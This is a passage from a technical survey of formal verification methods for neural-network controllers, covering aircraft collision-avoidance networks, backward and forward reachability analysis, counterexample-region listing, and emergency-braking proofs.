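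They also compared the search with the forward analysis in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), in which Julian and Kochenderfer verified HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by an early ACAS Xu. That verification took 227 processor-hours and 74 million cells for one fixed pair of speeds. At the same speeds, the backward search proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds. It ran on a machine with 128 virtual processors, so it used at most about two processor-hours. But the forward method can also account for sensor error and pilot delay, and its result does not depend on rounding.

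### Could these collisions explain the unproved cells?

The four collisions that Bak and Tran found do not explain any of the cells that Clavière and colleagues left unproved. Both studies use the same five networks for aircraft at the same altitude. The earlier study's speeds, 700 feet per second for the ownship and 600 for the intruder, fall within the ranges that Bak and Tran searched, but none of the four collisions happened near those speeds.

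The encounters also begin differently. In the first collision in the table, the ownship had already been turning for more than 40 seconds when the intruder came within 8,000 feet, so the aircraft never passed through any of the 2020 starting states, in which the ownship has been flying straight. Commands also take effect one second late in the 2020 model but immediately in the later one, and that delay could change whether a close encounter ends in a collision.

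The backward search could be adapted to the 2020 problem without much computation. With both speeds fixed and the aircraft level, a grid of 250 feet and 1.5 degrees gives 16 × 240 × 5 = 19,200 pieces, half as many as Bak and Tran checked in the one-minute comparison with HorizontalCAS. The search would have to delay each command by a second and stop at the 8,000-foot circle, where the last command must be "clear of conflict". Any collision confirmed this way would show that at least one unproved cell is dangerous.

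### Backward sets for other control loops

ACAS Xu suits this kind of search because it has only five commands to try. Many controllers can output any value in a range, and simply running their networks in reverse doesn't work. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. If a ReLU outputs zero, its input could have been any negative number, so the set of possible inputs has no lower limit. A layer's weights may also form a matrix with no inverse.

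The method uses the network only in the forward direction. It first ignores the network and computes a box that contains every state from which some permitted command would lead to the target. It then bounds the network's output over that box with straight lines, as in forward analysis. Finally, it keeps the states from which *every* command between those lines leads to the target. The network's actual command lies between the lines, so each of these states certainly reaches the target. The result is an inner set, which may miss other states that reach the target.

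If the target is the unsafe set, an inner set proves that certain starts are dangerous. Proving that other starts are safe requires an outer set, which includes every dangerous start. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) computes an outer set by bounding the network over the same kind of box and keeping the states from which *at least one* command within those bounds leads to the target. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2022) covers nonlinear plants as well as linear ones.

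Both sets are easy to compute for the small loop, where a next state above 1.5 is unsafe. Suppose the permitted commands run from −2 to 0. Only a start above 1.5 can then lead to a next state above 1.5, so the box is [1.5, 4]. Over this box, ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(x − 2) lies between the lines x − 2 and 0.8(x − 1.5). The next state lies between the same two lines, since the x terms cancel. The upper line exceeds 1.5 when x is above 3.375, and the lower line exceeds it when x is above 3.5. Every start up to 3.375 is therefore safe, every start above 3.5 is dangerous, and the starts in between are undecided.

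The result depends on the choice of lines. The constant 0 is also a valid lower bound for ReLU(x − 2), but it would make the inner set empty, so the analysis would prove no start dangerous. Everett and colleagues report that their inner sets can be empty even after they divide the box into cells. Over several steps, errors accumulate as they do in forward analysis, making the outer sets too large and the inner sets too small.

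Akinwande and colleagues distinguish between starts that *may* fail and starts that *must* fail, which matters when there are disturbances such as gusts. An outer set shows where danger could lie, so it has to contain every start that may fail, though some starts in it might be safe. An inner set proves danger only if every start in it must fail, so it leaves out starts that fail only in certain gusts.

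Backward analysis has developed more slowly than forward analysis. Akinwande and colleagues explain that methods based on a grid over all the states work naturally in reverse, but the computation they need rises steeply with the number of variables. Methods that follow a set through time handle many variables better but are designed to run forwards. For inner sets, Akinwande and colleagues offer three algorithms: a fast one, a precise one and a compromise between the two.

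### Using a failed proof to discard safe inputs

A failed proof can also narrow the search directly, because the computed set that touches the unsafe region often shows which inputs could lead there. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses this to shrink a network's input set while keeping every unsafe input. The method analyses a network alone, without a plant.

It represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all the points

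c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre, the vectors g are the generators and the numbers β are the factors. With two generators in a plane, this is a parallelogram. A linear layer of the network changes the centre and the generators but leaves the factors alone. At a ReLU layer, the method replaces the curve with a line plus an error, and each error adds a generator with its own factor. An input and its output therefore share the original factors, and a limit on the output becomes a limit on the input.

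Suppose an output y is unsafe when Ay ≤ b. Let c_y be the centre of the output zonotope, G the generators that belong to the original factors and E the generators that belong to the errors. Every unsafe input then satisfies

AGβ ≤ b − Ac_y + |AE|1,

where |AE|1 adds up the absolute values in each row of AE. This last term is the most that the errors could do to push the output into the unsafe set. If an input breaks the constraint, no possible error could make it unsafe, and the method can discard it.

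Koller and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each between −0.707 and 0.707. In terms of the factors, x₁ = β₁/√2 and x₂ = β₂/√2. The network's outputs are

y₁ = ReLU(1 + (β₁ − β₂)/2) and y₂ = ReLU((β₁ + β₂)/2).

The first ReLU's input is never negative, so y₁ is exactly 1 + (β₁ − β₂)/2 and ranges from 0 to 2. If values of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the proof fails, but only inputs with β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1 can produce unsafe values. These inputs fill a triangle in one corner, with an eighth of the original area.

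For the second output, y₂, the error term makes the method keep some safe inputs. The output's ReLU can receive negative inputs, so the method encloses y₂ as (1 + β₁ + β₂ + β₃)/4, where β₃ is an error factor. Suppose values of y₂ from 0.9 upwards are unsafe. With β₃ at 1, the worst case, the constraint becomes β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1.6. This keeps 2% of the inputs, but only 0.5% are truly unsafe, those with β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1.8. A second pass over the remaining corner removes the excess, because the ReLU's input is always positive there and the enclosure is exact.

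If repeated passes leave no inputs that could be unsafe, the method has proved the network safe on the original inputs. Otherwise, it looks for a counterexample by choosing the factors that push the computed output as far as possible in an unsafe direction, converting them to an input and running the real network on it. For y₁, these factors are β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1, and the true output is 2, a real violation. If neither step settles the question, the method splits the input set and treats the parts separately. Koller and colleagues found its performance competitive with the leading tools from the 2024 neural-network verification competition.

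For a collision-avoidance network, an unsafe output could be "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing. The method could find a small set containing every input that causes this mistake. But without modeling the plant as well, it couldn't show whether an encounter ever produces those inputs, or whether later commands would still prevent a collision. Kochdumper and colleagues' method for the oscillator uses the same kind of shared factors, but carries them through the physical equations.

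### Steering a forward search

A forward search simulates one start after another, so its success depends on how it chooses the next start. Widely used programs such as S-TaLiRo score each run by how close it came to violating the requirement, then use random optimisation to look for starts that come closer. Such a search may simulate many starts that cannot lead to a violation.

*NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) guides the search with a network trained on simulated runs. The network estimates the *inverse sensitivity*, which is how far to move the start to move a later state by a given amount. The search simulates a run, measures how far it ends from the unsafe set, moves the start part of the way the estimate suggests, and repeats. In the small loop, a start at 3 leads to 1. In that region, moving the later state by 0.6, to 1.6, requires moving the start by the same amount, so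 a start at 3.6 leads to a violation.

The periodic simulations keep errors in the estimate from building up. Goyal and colleagues tested NExG on 20 nonlinear systems with neural controllers and up to six state variables. NExG came closer to its targets than their earlier tool, NeuralExplorer, and cut training time by up to 65%. It also needed far fewer steps than S-TaLiRo to find violations. But it doesn't compute reachable sets, so it can't prove a region safe and exclude it from the search.

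*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines the two approaches, using reachable sets to discard safe behaviour before the search begins. In the systems it studies, the controller is ordinary program code and a neural network imitates the physical plant. The paper therefore tests whether reachable sets can guide a search, but it gives little evidence about how hard a neural controller is to analyse.

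A control program with k branches can take kᴴ different sequences of branches over H steps. Tsujio and colleagues arrange these sequences as a tree and first find the lowest and highest command that each branch can issue. They then compute one reachable set for all sequences that share the same beginning, with bounds on its score. If the lowest possible score is above zero, all those sequences are safe, and they drop that part of the tree. They send any sequences they can't resolve to S-TaLiRo.

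This works only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues replace the ReLUs with Bernstein polynomials, which are easy to bound because they always stay between their smallest and largest coefficients. For a water tank controlled by networks with four layers of 1,024 units, the Bernstein network's computed set had 2.5 times the volume of a box around sampled outputs, compared with about 220 times for the ReLU network. For a car engine, the largest Bernstein network's set still had about 20 times the volume of such a box.

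They tested the search on both systems. The tank's level had to stay at or below 8 for 30 seconds, and the car had to keep its speed below 100 miles per hour or its engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute. They increased H from 2 to 10 and gave each method three hours per run.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo alone | Timed out without finding any violation deep in the tree |
| The same guided search with ReLU networks | Left almost every sequence undecided, timed out and found no violations |
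| Rampo, an earlier tool that refines the tree without neural-network reachability | Searched the whole tree but found fewer violations |
| RampoNN | Found the most violations, including some in the engine at H = 10 that no other method found |

Tsujio and colleagues report that RampoNN accelerated the search by up to 98.27%, which would make it up to about 58 times as fast if the figure means a cut in running time. The ReLU networks used for comparison also imitated the plants less accurately. On the water tank, their prediction errors were more than 20 times as large, so loose bounds may not be the only reason the ReLU version failed.

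Another test used RampoNN to check the engine controller as a developer repaired it. RampoNN found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds. The developer then added a safety mode for speeds above 80. The tool proved that the old failure could no longer happen, but found a new one in the switch to the safety mode. After another repair, RampoNN ran for 17 minutes and found no violations.

### When a search finds nothing

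The third version of the engine controller may still be unsafe. RampoNN proved most of its behaviour safe but left a few sequences undecided. S-TaLiRo searched those sequences, but it is a random optimiser and can miss a violation. Tsujio and colleagues therefore describe their method as sound but not complete. Even the proof depends on a correct bound for the difference between the plant and the network that imitates it.

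Bak and Tran measured how easily random simulation can miss real collisions. They ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations of ACAS Xu, a system they already knew to be unsafe. When the aircraft flew level, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When they were closing in altitude, the average was 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches contained no collisions. Random sampling also missed whole types of collision. In 150 million level encounters, it found none with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second or an intruder slower than 928. The backward search found one with an ownship at 882 feet per second and another with an intruder at 390.

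A random search that finds no failures puts an upper limit on how common failures are likely to be. After n independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n starts fail. For 1.5 million runs, that is two in a million. The limit holds only for starts drawn in the same way as the simulated ones, so it may not apply to real traffic, and it can't rule out a rare collision in a particular cell. A guided search gives no such limit because it chooses each start based on earlier runs.

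An exhaustive backward search that runs out of earlier states proves that the rounded system can't reach a collision at any of the times checked. The original networks could still fail, because they may issue a different command between two grid points. Bak and Tran suggest that an aircraft could instead carry the rounded controller, which behaves like a large lookup table. The proof would then apply to the system that flies. For a small enough network, an analyst can also list every unsafe input region exactly, without rounding.

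If a random or guided search found no collision in any unproved cell of the ACAS Xu map, coverage would stay at 90.3%, but the search could still help engineers decide where to use computing time. Cells where a thorough search finds no collision are good candidates for finer splitting or a longer time limit. If the search confirms a collision, no amount of splitting will prove that whole cell safe.

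## Listing every unsafe region of a vertical collision-avoidance network

Most of the methods described so far follow the physical system through time, forwards or backwards. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid this. They start from a rule, already proved for the physical system, that describes the safe commands in each state. They then check whether a network breaks the rule anywhere in its input range and, if it does, list every region where this happens.

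The method was applied to eight networks that tell pilots to climb or descend. Two never broke the safety rule when the other aircraft flew level. The other six broke it in nearly 114,000 regions in total.

### Proving the rule before looking at the network

The method is easiest to follow in their cruise-control example, which is simpler than the one in the first section. The car in front holds a constant speed. The state is the gap p and its rate of change v, which is negative when the cars are getting closer. The network chooses an acceleration at least once every T seconds, and the maximum braking is B. At full braking, the gap shrinks by another v²/(2B) before the cars stop getting closer, so a state is safe only if p is at least that large.

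The rule always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its speed only if

p + Tv > v²/(2B),

which means that the gap will still be long enough at the next decision. A similar condition covers every other acceleration. Teuber and colleagues set B to 100 and T to 0.1. With a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, braking uses up 3.125. Holding speed for a tenth of a second would leave a gap of only 2.5, so the rule forbids it.

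The proof of the rule is by induction. If the gap is long enough now and the car obeys the rule, the gap will be long enough at the next decision, and so on for a trip of any length. Teuber and colleagues did this proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which software decisions alternate with physical motion. The proof doesn't involve a network, so they can reuse it after every retraining.

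The remaining check involves only the network, and asks whether its output obeys the rule in every state with a long enough gap. This doesn't require computing reachable sets from one step to the next, so errors can't accumulate over time. Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that compute reachable sets over time, on 0.009% of the states. Only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the cars would not collide within 0.1 seconds. Their own tool, N³V, took 124 seconds to prove a retrained network safe for unlimited time in all states except those with very short gaps.

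N³V always determines whether the network obeys the rule, but a network can break the rule and still never cause a crash. N³V's guarantee is therefore consistent with Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem that no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it stays safe over unlimited time.

### From one counterexample to a whole region

At a counterexample, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing this pattern reduces the whole network to a single linear function, which applies to every input that produces the same pattern. Each ReLU imposes one linear inequality on the input, so these inputs form a polytope, a flat-sided body. For the cruise control, which has two inputs, the polytope is a polygon.

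In the small loop from the first section, the counterexample x = 4 lies on the piece [2, 4], where the next state is always x − 2. Solving x − 2 > 1.5 shows that every start on this piece above 3.5 breaks the limit of 1.5. Teuber and colleagues define the counterexample region as the whole piece, although three quarters of it is safe.

To find all such regions, N³V uses nnenum, the faster of the two tools that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran on ACAS Xu. nnenum carries a set of inputs through the network layer by layer and splits the set wherever a ReLU could be either active or inactive. The network is linear on each final piece, and nnenum keeps the pieces that can produce a forbidden output. An analyst can get the same list from a verifier that returns one counterexample at a time by excluding each region found and running the verifier again.

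nnenum accepts only linear conditions, but the braking distance depends on the square of the speed. N³V therefore encloses each curve between straight lines, which can cause false alarms. In a deliberately coarse example, Teuber and colleagues replace the braking distance for all closing speeds between 50 and 100 with its value at 100, which is 50. At a closing speed of 60, a gap of 30 would then count as too short, although braking takes only 18.

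The exact solver Z3 removes these false alarms by checking each candidate region for an input that breaks the original quadratic rule. A linear function replaces the network within each region, so the solver's only unknowns are the network's inputs, however many units the network has. Teuber and colleagues prove that the combined procedure reports a violation exactly when one exists within the chosen input range.

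For a cruise-control network with 256 units, the run took 87 seconds and the solver discarded 1,889 false regions. Without the straight-line enclosures, the run took 228 seconds and the solver discarded 5,658. Six general-purpose solvers that received the whole network as one formula gave no answer, three of them after 12 hours.

Rules for aircraft are also hard to check because they consist of many cases joined by "and" and "or". One aircraft network could require checking up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions. N³V first cuts the input range into tiles that don't overlap, then collects all the forbidden outputs for each tile, so nnenum doesn't have to analyse the same inputs repeatedly. This left about 19,000 queries.

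### The rule for climbing and descending

The aircraft networks come from VerticalCAS, a simplified system based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, which is meant for commercial aircraft. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained nine networks to imitate the VerticalCAS table of scores, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, so they are larger than the vertical-avoidance networks in the yearly verification competition. The inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time left until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A near collision occurs if they are also within 100 feet vertically at that time.

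In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) had already proved the rule for two aircraft flying head-on at a constant closing speed. They assumed that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and that the pilot obeys each advisory at once. An advisory is safe if it prevents any near collision "even if followed forever".

Suppose the ownship has vertical speed v and the advisory is to climb at a speed of at least u, with an acceleration of at least a. The lowest path that the pilot may fly has height

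vt + at²/2 until the aircraft reaches speed u, and ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that.

The advisory is safe if the intruder stays more than 100 feet below this path whenever the aircraft are close horizontally. The pilot may climb faster, but that only adds to the separation.

Suppose the ownship is descending at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and a level intruder is ahead at the same altitude. The system orders a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. The ownship needs about six seconds to reach that climb rate. After eight seconds it is only 45 feet above its original altitude, and it takes about 10.2 seconds to gain 100 feet. The rule therefore forbids the climb if the two aircraft will be close horizontally in eight seconds. It allows the ownship to keep descending, which would take it 200 feet below the intruder by then.

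### Two safe networks and six unsafe ones

Teuber and colleagues checked eight of the networks against this rule for an intruder in level flight. The checks covered relative altitudes of up to 8,000 feet, ownship vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft come close horizontally. The runs took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | First counterexample (hours) | Full run (hours) |
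|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 0.04 | 5.45 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 0.08 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 0.97 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 0.36 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 1.39 | 3.66 |
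| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 0.53 | 4.45 |

One of the two proofs required the exact solver. The straight-line enclosures alone produced apparent violations of the rule by the "do not climb" network, all of them false alarms.

In one of the unsafe cases, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then ordered a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and a near collision followed six seconds later. Such a late reversal is dangerous because the aircraft takes time to change direction. By a rough calculation, an aircraft climbing at exactly 1,500 feet per minute that responds with the required acceleration, a third of gravity, keeps rising for more than two seconds. Six seconds after the order, it is only about 33 feet lower than when the order came, whereas it would be 150 feet higher if it had kept climbing.

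### When a broken rule does not mean a collision

In the cruise-control example, breaking the rule is almost as bad as crashing. If the car follows a forbidden command for the full tenth of a second and the gap is still closing, the gap is then too short for even full braking to prevent a crash.

The aircraft rule is much stricter than it needs to be, because it evaluates each advisory as if the system could never change it. When Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the designers of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, the designers considered many of the violations false alarms. The system often starts with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep getting closer. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second category, *safeable* advisories, which are either already safe or can be made safe by a later advisory.

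The rule also sets no upper limit on how fast the pilot may climb, so it forbids a climb whenever a level intruder is ahead and above, even if the ownship could never climb fast enough to reach it.

A counterexample to the rule is a command that the safety proof doesn't cover, and it may or may not lead to a near collision. Teuber and colleagues show a near collision for each of the six unsafe networks, but they don't report how many regions lead to one if the network can keep changing its advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* analyses the whole encounter instead and reports a proof that similar vertical networks are safe. That proof assumes limits on how the aircraft can move, and relaxing them led to potentially unsafe encounters.

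Julian and colleagues had already checked the VerticalCAS networks against the more lenient standard, which allows for later corrections, and still found problems. They looked for cases in which a network gave an advisory that was not safeable although a safeable one existed. Of their 42,032 separate queries, each of which could return at most one counterexample, 3,957 (about 9%) returned one.

Some of these counterexamples were artefacts. In certain states, the climb advisory stops being safeable exactly where the descend advisory becomes safeable, and no other advisory is safeable nearby. To pass the test, a network would have to switch its advice at precisely that point, which a trained approximation is unlikely to do. Julian and colleagues suggested testing only the states in which at least two advisories are safeable.

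They also found violations after "do not climb" and "do not descend", the two advisories for which Teuber and colleagues later reported proofs. Most of these violations were "clear of conflict" advisories, which the later study ignored. The rest may have arisen because the two studies covered different states. The 2019 search included every state with a safeable advisory, whereas the later proofs assume the encounter begins in a state where an initial advisory would be safe if the pilot followed it forever.

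### Why the number of regions is a poor measure of danger

The network with 49,428 regions in the table is not necessarily nine times as dangerous as the one with 5,259, because a region can be large or tiny and much of it may be safe, as in the small loop. The count also depends on how many linear pieces the network has in the unsafe part of its input range, and a piece that extends across several tiles may be counted more than once.

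The volume of the unsafe regions would be more informative. Teuber and colleagues give one for the cruise control, where about 3% of the inputs led to unsafe commands, but not for the aircraft. Like coverage, though, volume doesn't show how often a system enters the unsafe states. In another of their experiments, a network steered a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles for 30,000 time steps without a crash, yet the analysis found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input range. A crash required a sequence of gusts that random simulation almost never produced.

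Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) provide a more direct test in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They applied the same method to a car following another on a highway, then used a representative input from each region to look for crashes in a simulator. They did this for two networks, the second smaller and trained on more emergency braking.

| | First network | Second network |
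|---|---|---|
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from the regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from the regions, front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, front car braking hard | 996 | 0 |

The second network had fewer regions, but the simulations that started from them produced nine times as many crashes in ordinary traffic. In random runs with a braking front car, however, the second network never crashed, while the first almost always did. The comparison isn't exact, because the second network's tests assumed stronger brakes and its regions covered traffic with up to five cars. Still, the number of regions did not predict either crash count.

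For the second network, 181 of the crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of those with a braking front car still happened when Prebet and colleagues replaced the network's command with an emergency stop. This should have been impossible under the proved rule. The simulator caused these emergency-stop crashes by advancing the cars in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. In almost all of these cases, the car still crashed under the network's own command with the finer steps.

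### Clear of conflict and other exclusions

The largest gap in the aircraft analysis is that Teuber and colleagues ignored "clear of conflict", the advisory that lets the pilot do anything, because the model behind their rule doesn't include it. An advisory that permits every movement can hardly be safe if the pilot follows it forever. But it can also be the wrong advice, and it accounted for 2,605 of the 3,957 counterexamples, about two thirds, in the 2019 search by Julian and colleagues. In some of them, the network reported no conflict even though a collision was imminent. The two networks that passed could make the same mistake and still pass.

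Jeannin and colleagues give a suitable rule in a second model. The system may issue no advisory if some advisory would still be safe after the longest possible wait for the system's next decision and the pilot's reaction. This model also drops the assumption that pilots respond at once. The ACAS X specification allows them up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory, almost as long as the whole encounter in the reversal described above.

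The results in the table also apply only to intruders in level flight. Teuber and colleagues ran a separate, non-exhaustive search with climbing and descending intruders and found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed. In one, the previous advisory was "do not climb", and the network then advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute that led to a near collision. In these counterexamples, the advised vertical speed is taken as relative to the intruder's, which makes no difference when the intruder is level.

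Even a complete search of this kind would cover only encounters in which the intruder flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes this restriction by treating the encounter as a game in which both pilots make their own decisions. An advisory then has to work whatever the intruder does, so the ownship may need to manoeuvre more sharply.

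### How the work grows with the network

Each ReLU can be in one of two conditions, so a network with N units could have as many as 2ᴺ linear pieces. For 270 units, that is about 2 × 10⁸¹. Teuber and colleagues give a worst-case running time proportional to

2 to the power of (M + N + 2ᴵ),

where M is the number of separate conditions in the query and I is the number of inputs. The inputs matter most, because they appear in an exponent within the exponent. This comes from the exact solver, and it would be far worse if the solver had to handle the whole network, since N would then join I in the inner exponent.

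Actual runs stay far below this limit because many units stay in the same state over all the relevant inputs, and controllers like these have few inputs. But the largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 units, and size remained a constraint a year later. Prebet and colleagues reduced their second highway network to two layers of 16 units because the time needed to list the regions grows exponentially with the network's size. Listing them all still took 1.9 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for the first network.

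The later work has done more to extend the rules than to handle larger networks. The highway rule allows the front car to brake or accelerate at any moment, and the following car's reaction time and braking power can vary within limits. For aircraft, Jeannin and colleagues' original rule refers to every future moment, which makes it slow to evaluate, so they also derived an explicit version that needs only the current state. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which covers how to rewrite a rule without losing its proof, shows that the safety proof carries over to the explicit version with little extra work.

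A developer who only needs to know whether a network breaks the rule can stop the search at the first counterexample. For the network with the most regions, that took about two and a half minutes instead of five and a half hours. If a network obeys the rule, the search must cover the whole input range to prove it.

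## Emergency braking: searching for the range of conditions that can be proved safe

A speed limit is easier to act on than a list of unsafe regions. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) looked for such limits in a car with a neural network that brakes when an obstacle appears ahead. They computed reachable sets for increasing initial speeds until the proof failed. The highest speed they could prove safe was 26 metres per second (94 km/h) with the obstacle 90 to 100 metres away, and 4 metres per second (14 km/h) with it 10 to 20 metres away.

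### The car, the network and the requirement

The obstacle is a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance d to it and the car's speed v, and the model updates both every fifteenth of a second:

next d = d − v/15, next v = v + u/15,

where u is the acceleration, which is negative during braking. A network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLUs takes in d and v and outputs a braking command between 0 and 1. A second network, with 80 units, converts this command and the speed into an acceleration.

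Tran and colleagues trained the first network by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) over 1,000 runs in the driving simulator CARLA. The reward penalised collisions, according to the force of impact, and stopping too far from the obstacle. Training runs began with the car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h, roughly 100 metres from the obstacle. In one run with the trained network, the car started 97.3 metres away at 25.55 metres per second and stopped 1.88 metres short of the obstacle after 8.5 seconds.

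The safety requirement is that the time to collision, assuming the current acceleration continues, must always exceed the time a full-braking stop would take, about v/12.5 seconds. As long as the car meets this requirement, full braking can still prevent a crash.

The requirement is stricter than avoiding a collision, so a car that breaks it may still be able to stop in time. Full braking stops the car within v²/25 metres, but a car holding a constant speed meets the requirement only if the obstacle is more than v²/12.5 metres away, twice as far. At 25 metres per second, the obstacle must be more than 50 metres away, although the car can stop within 25.

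### Star sets keep each command with its state

A star set is a more flexible version of the zonotope described earlier. It consists of all the points

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_m v_m,

where c is the centre, the v's are fixed vectors and the factors α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. In a zonotope, each factor simply ranges from −1 to 1.

A linear layer changes only the centre and the vectors, as with zonotopes. Where a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the exact algorithm splits the set in two, as nnenum does. It adds one inequality to each piece and sets the ReLU's output to zero in the negative piece.

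In the small loop from the first section, we can write the starting states in [0, 4] as x = 2 + 2α, with α between −1 and 1. The first ReLU needs no cut because x is never negative. The second receives 2α, which changes sign at α = 0, so the algorithm cuts there. The next state is 0 on the lower piece and 2α on the upper one. It exceeds the limit of 1.5 when α is above 0.75, so the dangerous starting states are exactly those with x above 3.5.

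The state and the command depend on the same factors, so the algorithm never pairs a state with a command that the network would not issue in that state. An older method used polyhedra, which can describe the same flat-sided shapes, but it lost the link between the braking command and the speed. The second network needs both, so the method had to allow every combination. Tran and colleagues compared the methods for starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and starting speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The polyhedron method's error grew so fast that its sets were useless after two steps, and it could not prove the requirement. Plain intervals failed in the same way.

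The exact algorithm becomes slow because the number of stars grows over time. The overapproximate algorithm limits this growth by enclosing all the stars in a single box after each step and continuing from that box.

| Steps | Exact (seconds) | Overapproximate (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 163 | 43 |
| 50 | 831 | 104 |

For the first 45 steps, the boxes were almost as tight as the exact sets, and only slightly looser after that. They were tight enough to prove the requirement for 60 steps. But the starting set spans only half a metre in distance and 0.3 metres per second in speed. A box includes the shortest distance combined with the highest speed, even if no run reaches both at once, and this probably loses more precision when the starting set is wider.

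### Raising the speed until the proof fails

The search covers distances from 10 to 100 metres and speeds up to 35 metres per second, leaving out starts from which even full braking would end in a crash. Tran and colleagues divided the distances into nine bands and searched each one as follows:

1. Choose a range of speeds for which the proof succeeds.
2. Raise the upper end of the range by a small step.
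3. Attempt the proof again, for 50 time steps.
4. Repeat until the proof fails, and report the last speed that succeeded.

The last column of the results below comes from the stopping distance v²/25, measured from the near edge of each band.

| Distance (m) | Highest speed proved (m/s) | Highest speed at which full braking avoids a crash (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 22.4 |
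| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35 (highest speed considered) |
| 60–70 | 19 | 35 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 35 |
| 80–90 | 24 | 35 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 35 |

The speeds proved safe are far below what the brakes could handle. At 11 metres per second and a distance of 40 metres, a car has 3.6 seconds before a collision and needs 0.9 seconds to stop. If the proof fails there, the trouble must arise later in the run, either because the network brakes too little or because the computed sets are too loose. The paper reports no counterexamples for the braking system, so the cause is unknown. Training used speeds up to 27.8 metres per second, and most of them are above the proved limit even in the farthest band.

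The search itself takes a manageable amount of time. The results are whole numbers, which suggests steps of 1 metre per second. Starting from 1, that would take 134 successful proofs and nine failed ones, or about four hours at 104 seconds each. Wider starting sets would probably take longer.

The 50 steps last only 3.3 seconds, while the car took 8.5 seconds to stop in the example run. VeriVITAL's *Control Systems*, a tutorial for the same verification tool, NNV, uses the same number of steps. A car that started 40 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second and never braked would still be almost 7 metres away when the analysis ended, and would have broken the requirement only in the last few steps. The table therefore shows that full braking remains possible for 3.3 seconds, not that the network eventually stops the car. To rule out a crash, engineers would need a proof that covers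 more time or a fallback controller that brakes fully before the 3.3 seconds are up.

### Does safety change only once?

Tran and colleagues stopped at the first failed proof, so they didn't establish that every speed above the limit is unsafe, and a higher speed might be safe. They say they determined "the entire region" of safe starts, but that would require showing both that every speed up to the limit is safe and that every speed above it is unsafe.

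The first part depends on which speeds each proof covered. If every range started near zero, the last successful proof covers all the lower speeds as well. The paper describes raising the upper end of the range, which fits this reading, but it doesn't give the lower ends. If the range was instead narrow and moved upwards, each position would need its own proof, with no gaps between them. Testing the highest speed alone would be enough only if slower starts were always safer.

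*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) shows that a lower starting speed can make a collision more likely. In one example, the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared when the obstacle is more than 11 metres away, and at 10 metres per second squared when it is closer. The detector has a 50% chance of noticing the obstacle each second. Starting 20 metres away at 9 metres per second, the car has a 50% chance of avoiding a collision. At 8 metres per second, the chance is only 34%, because after one second the car is still 12 metres away, too far for the harder braking to apply.

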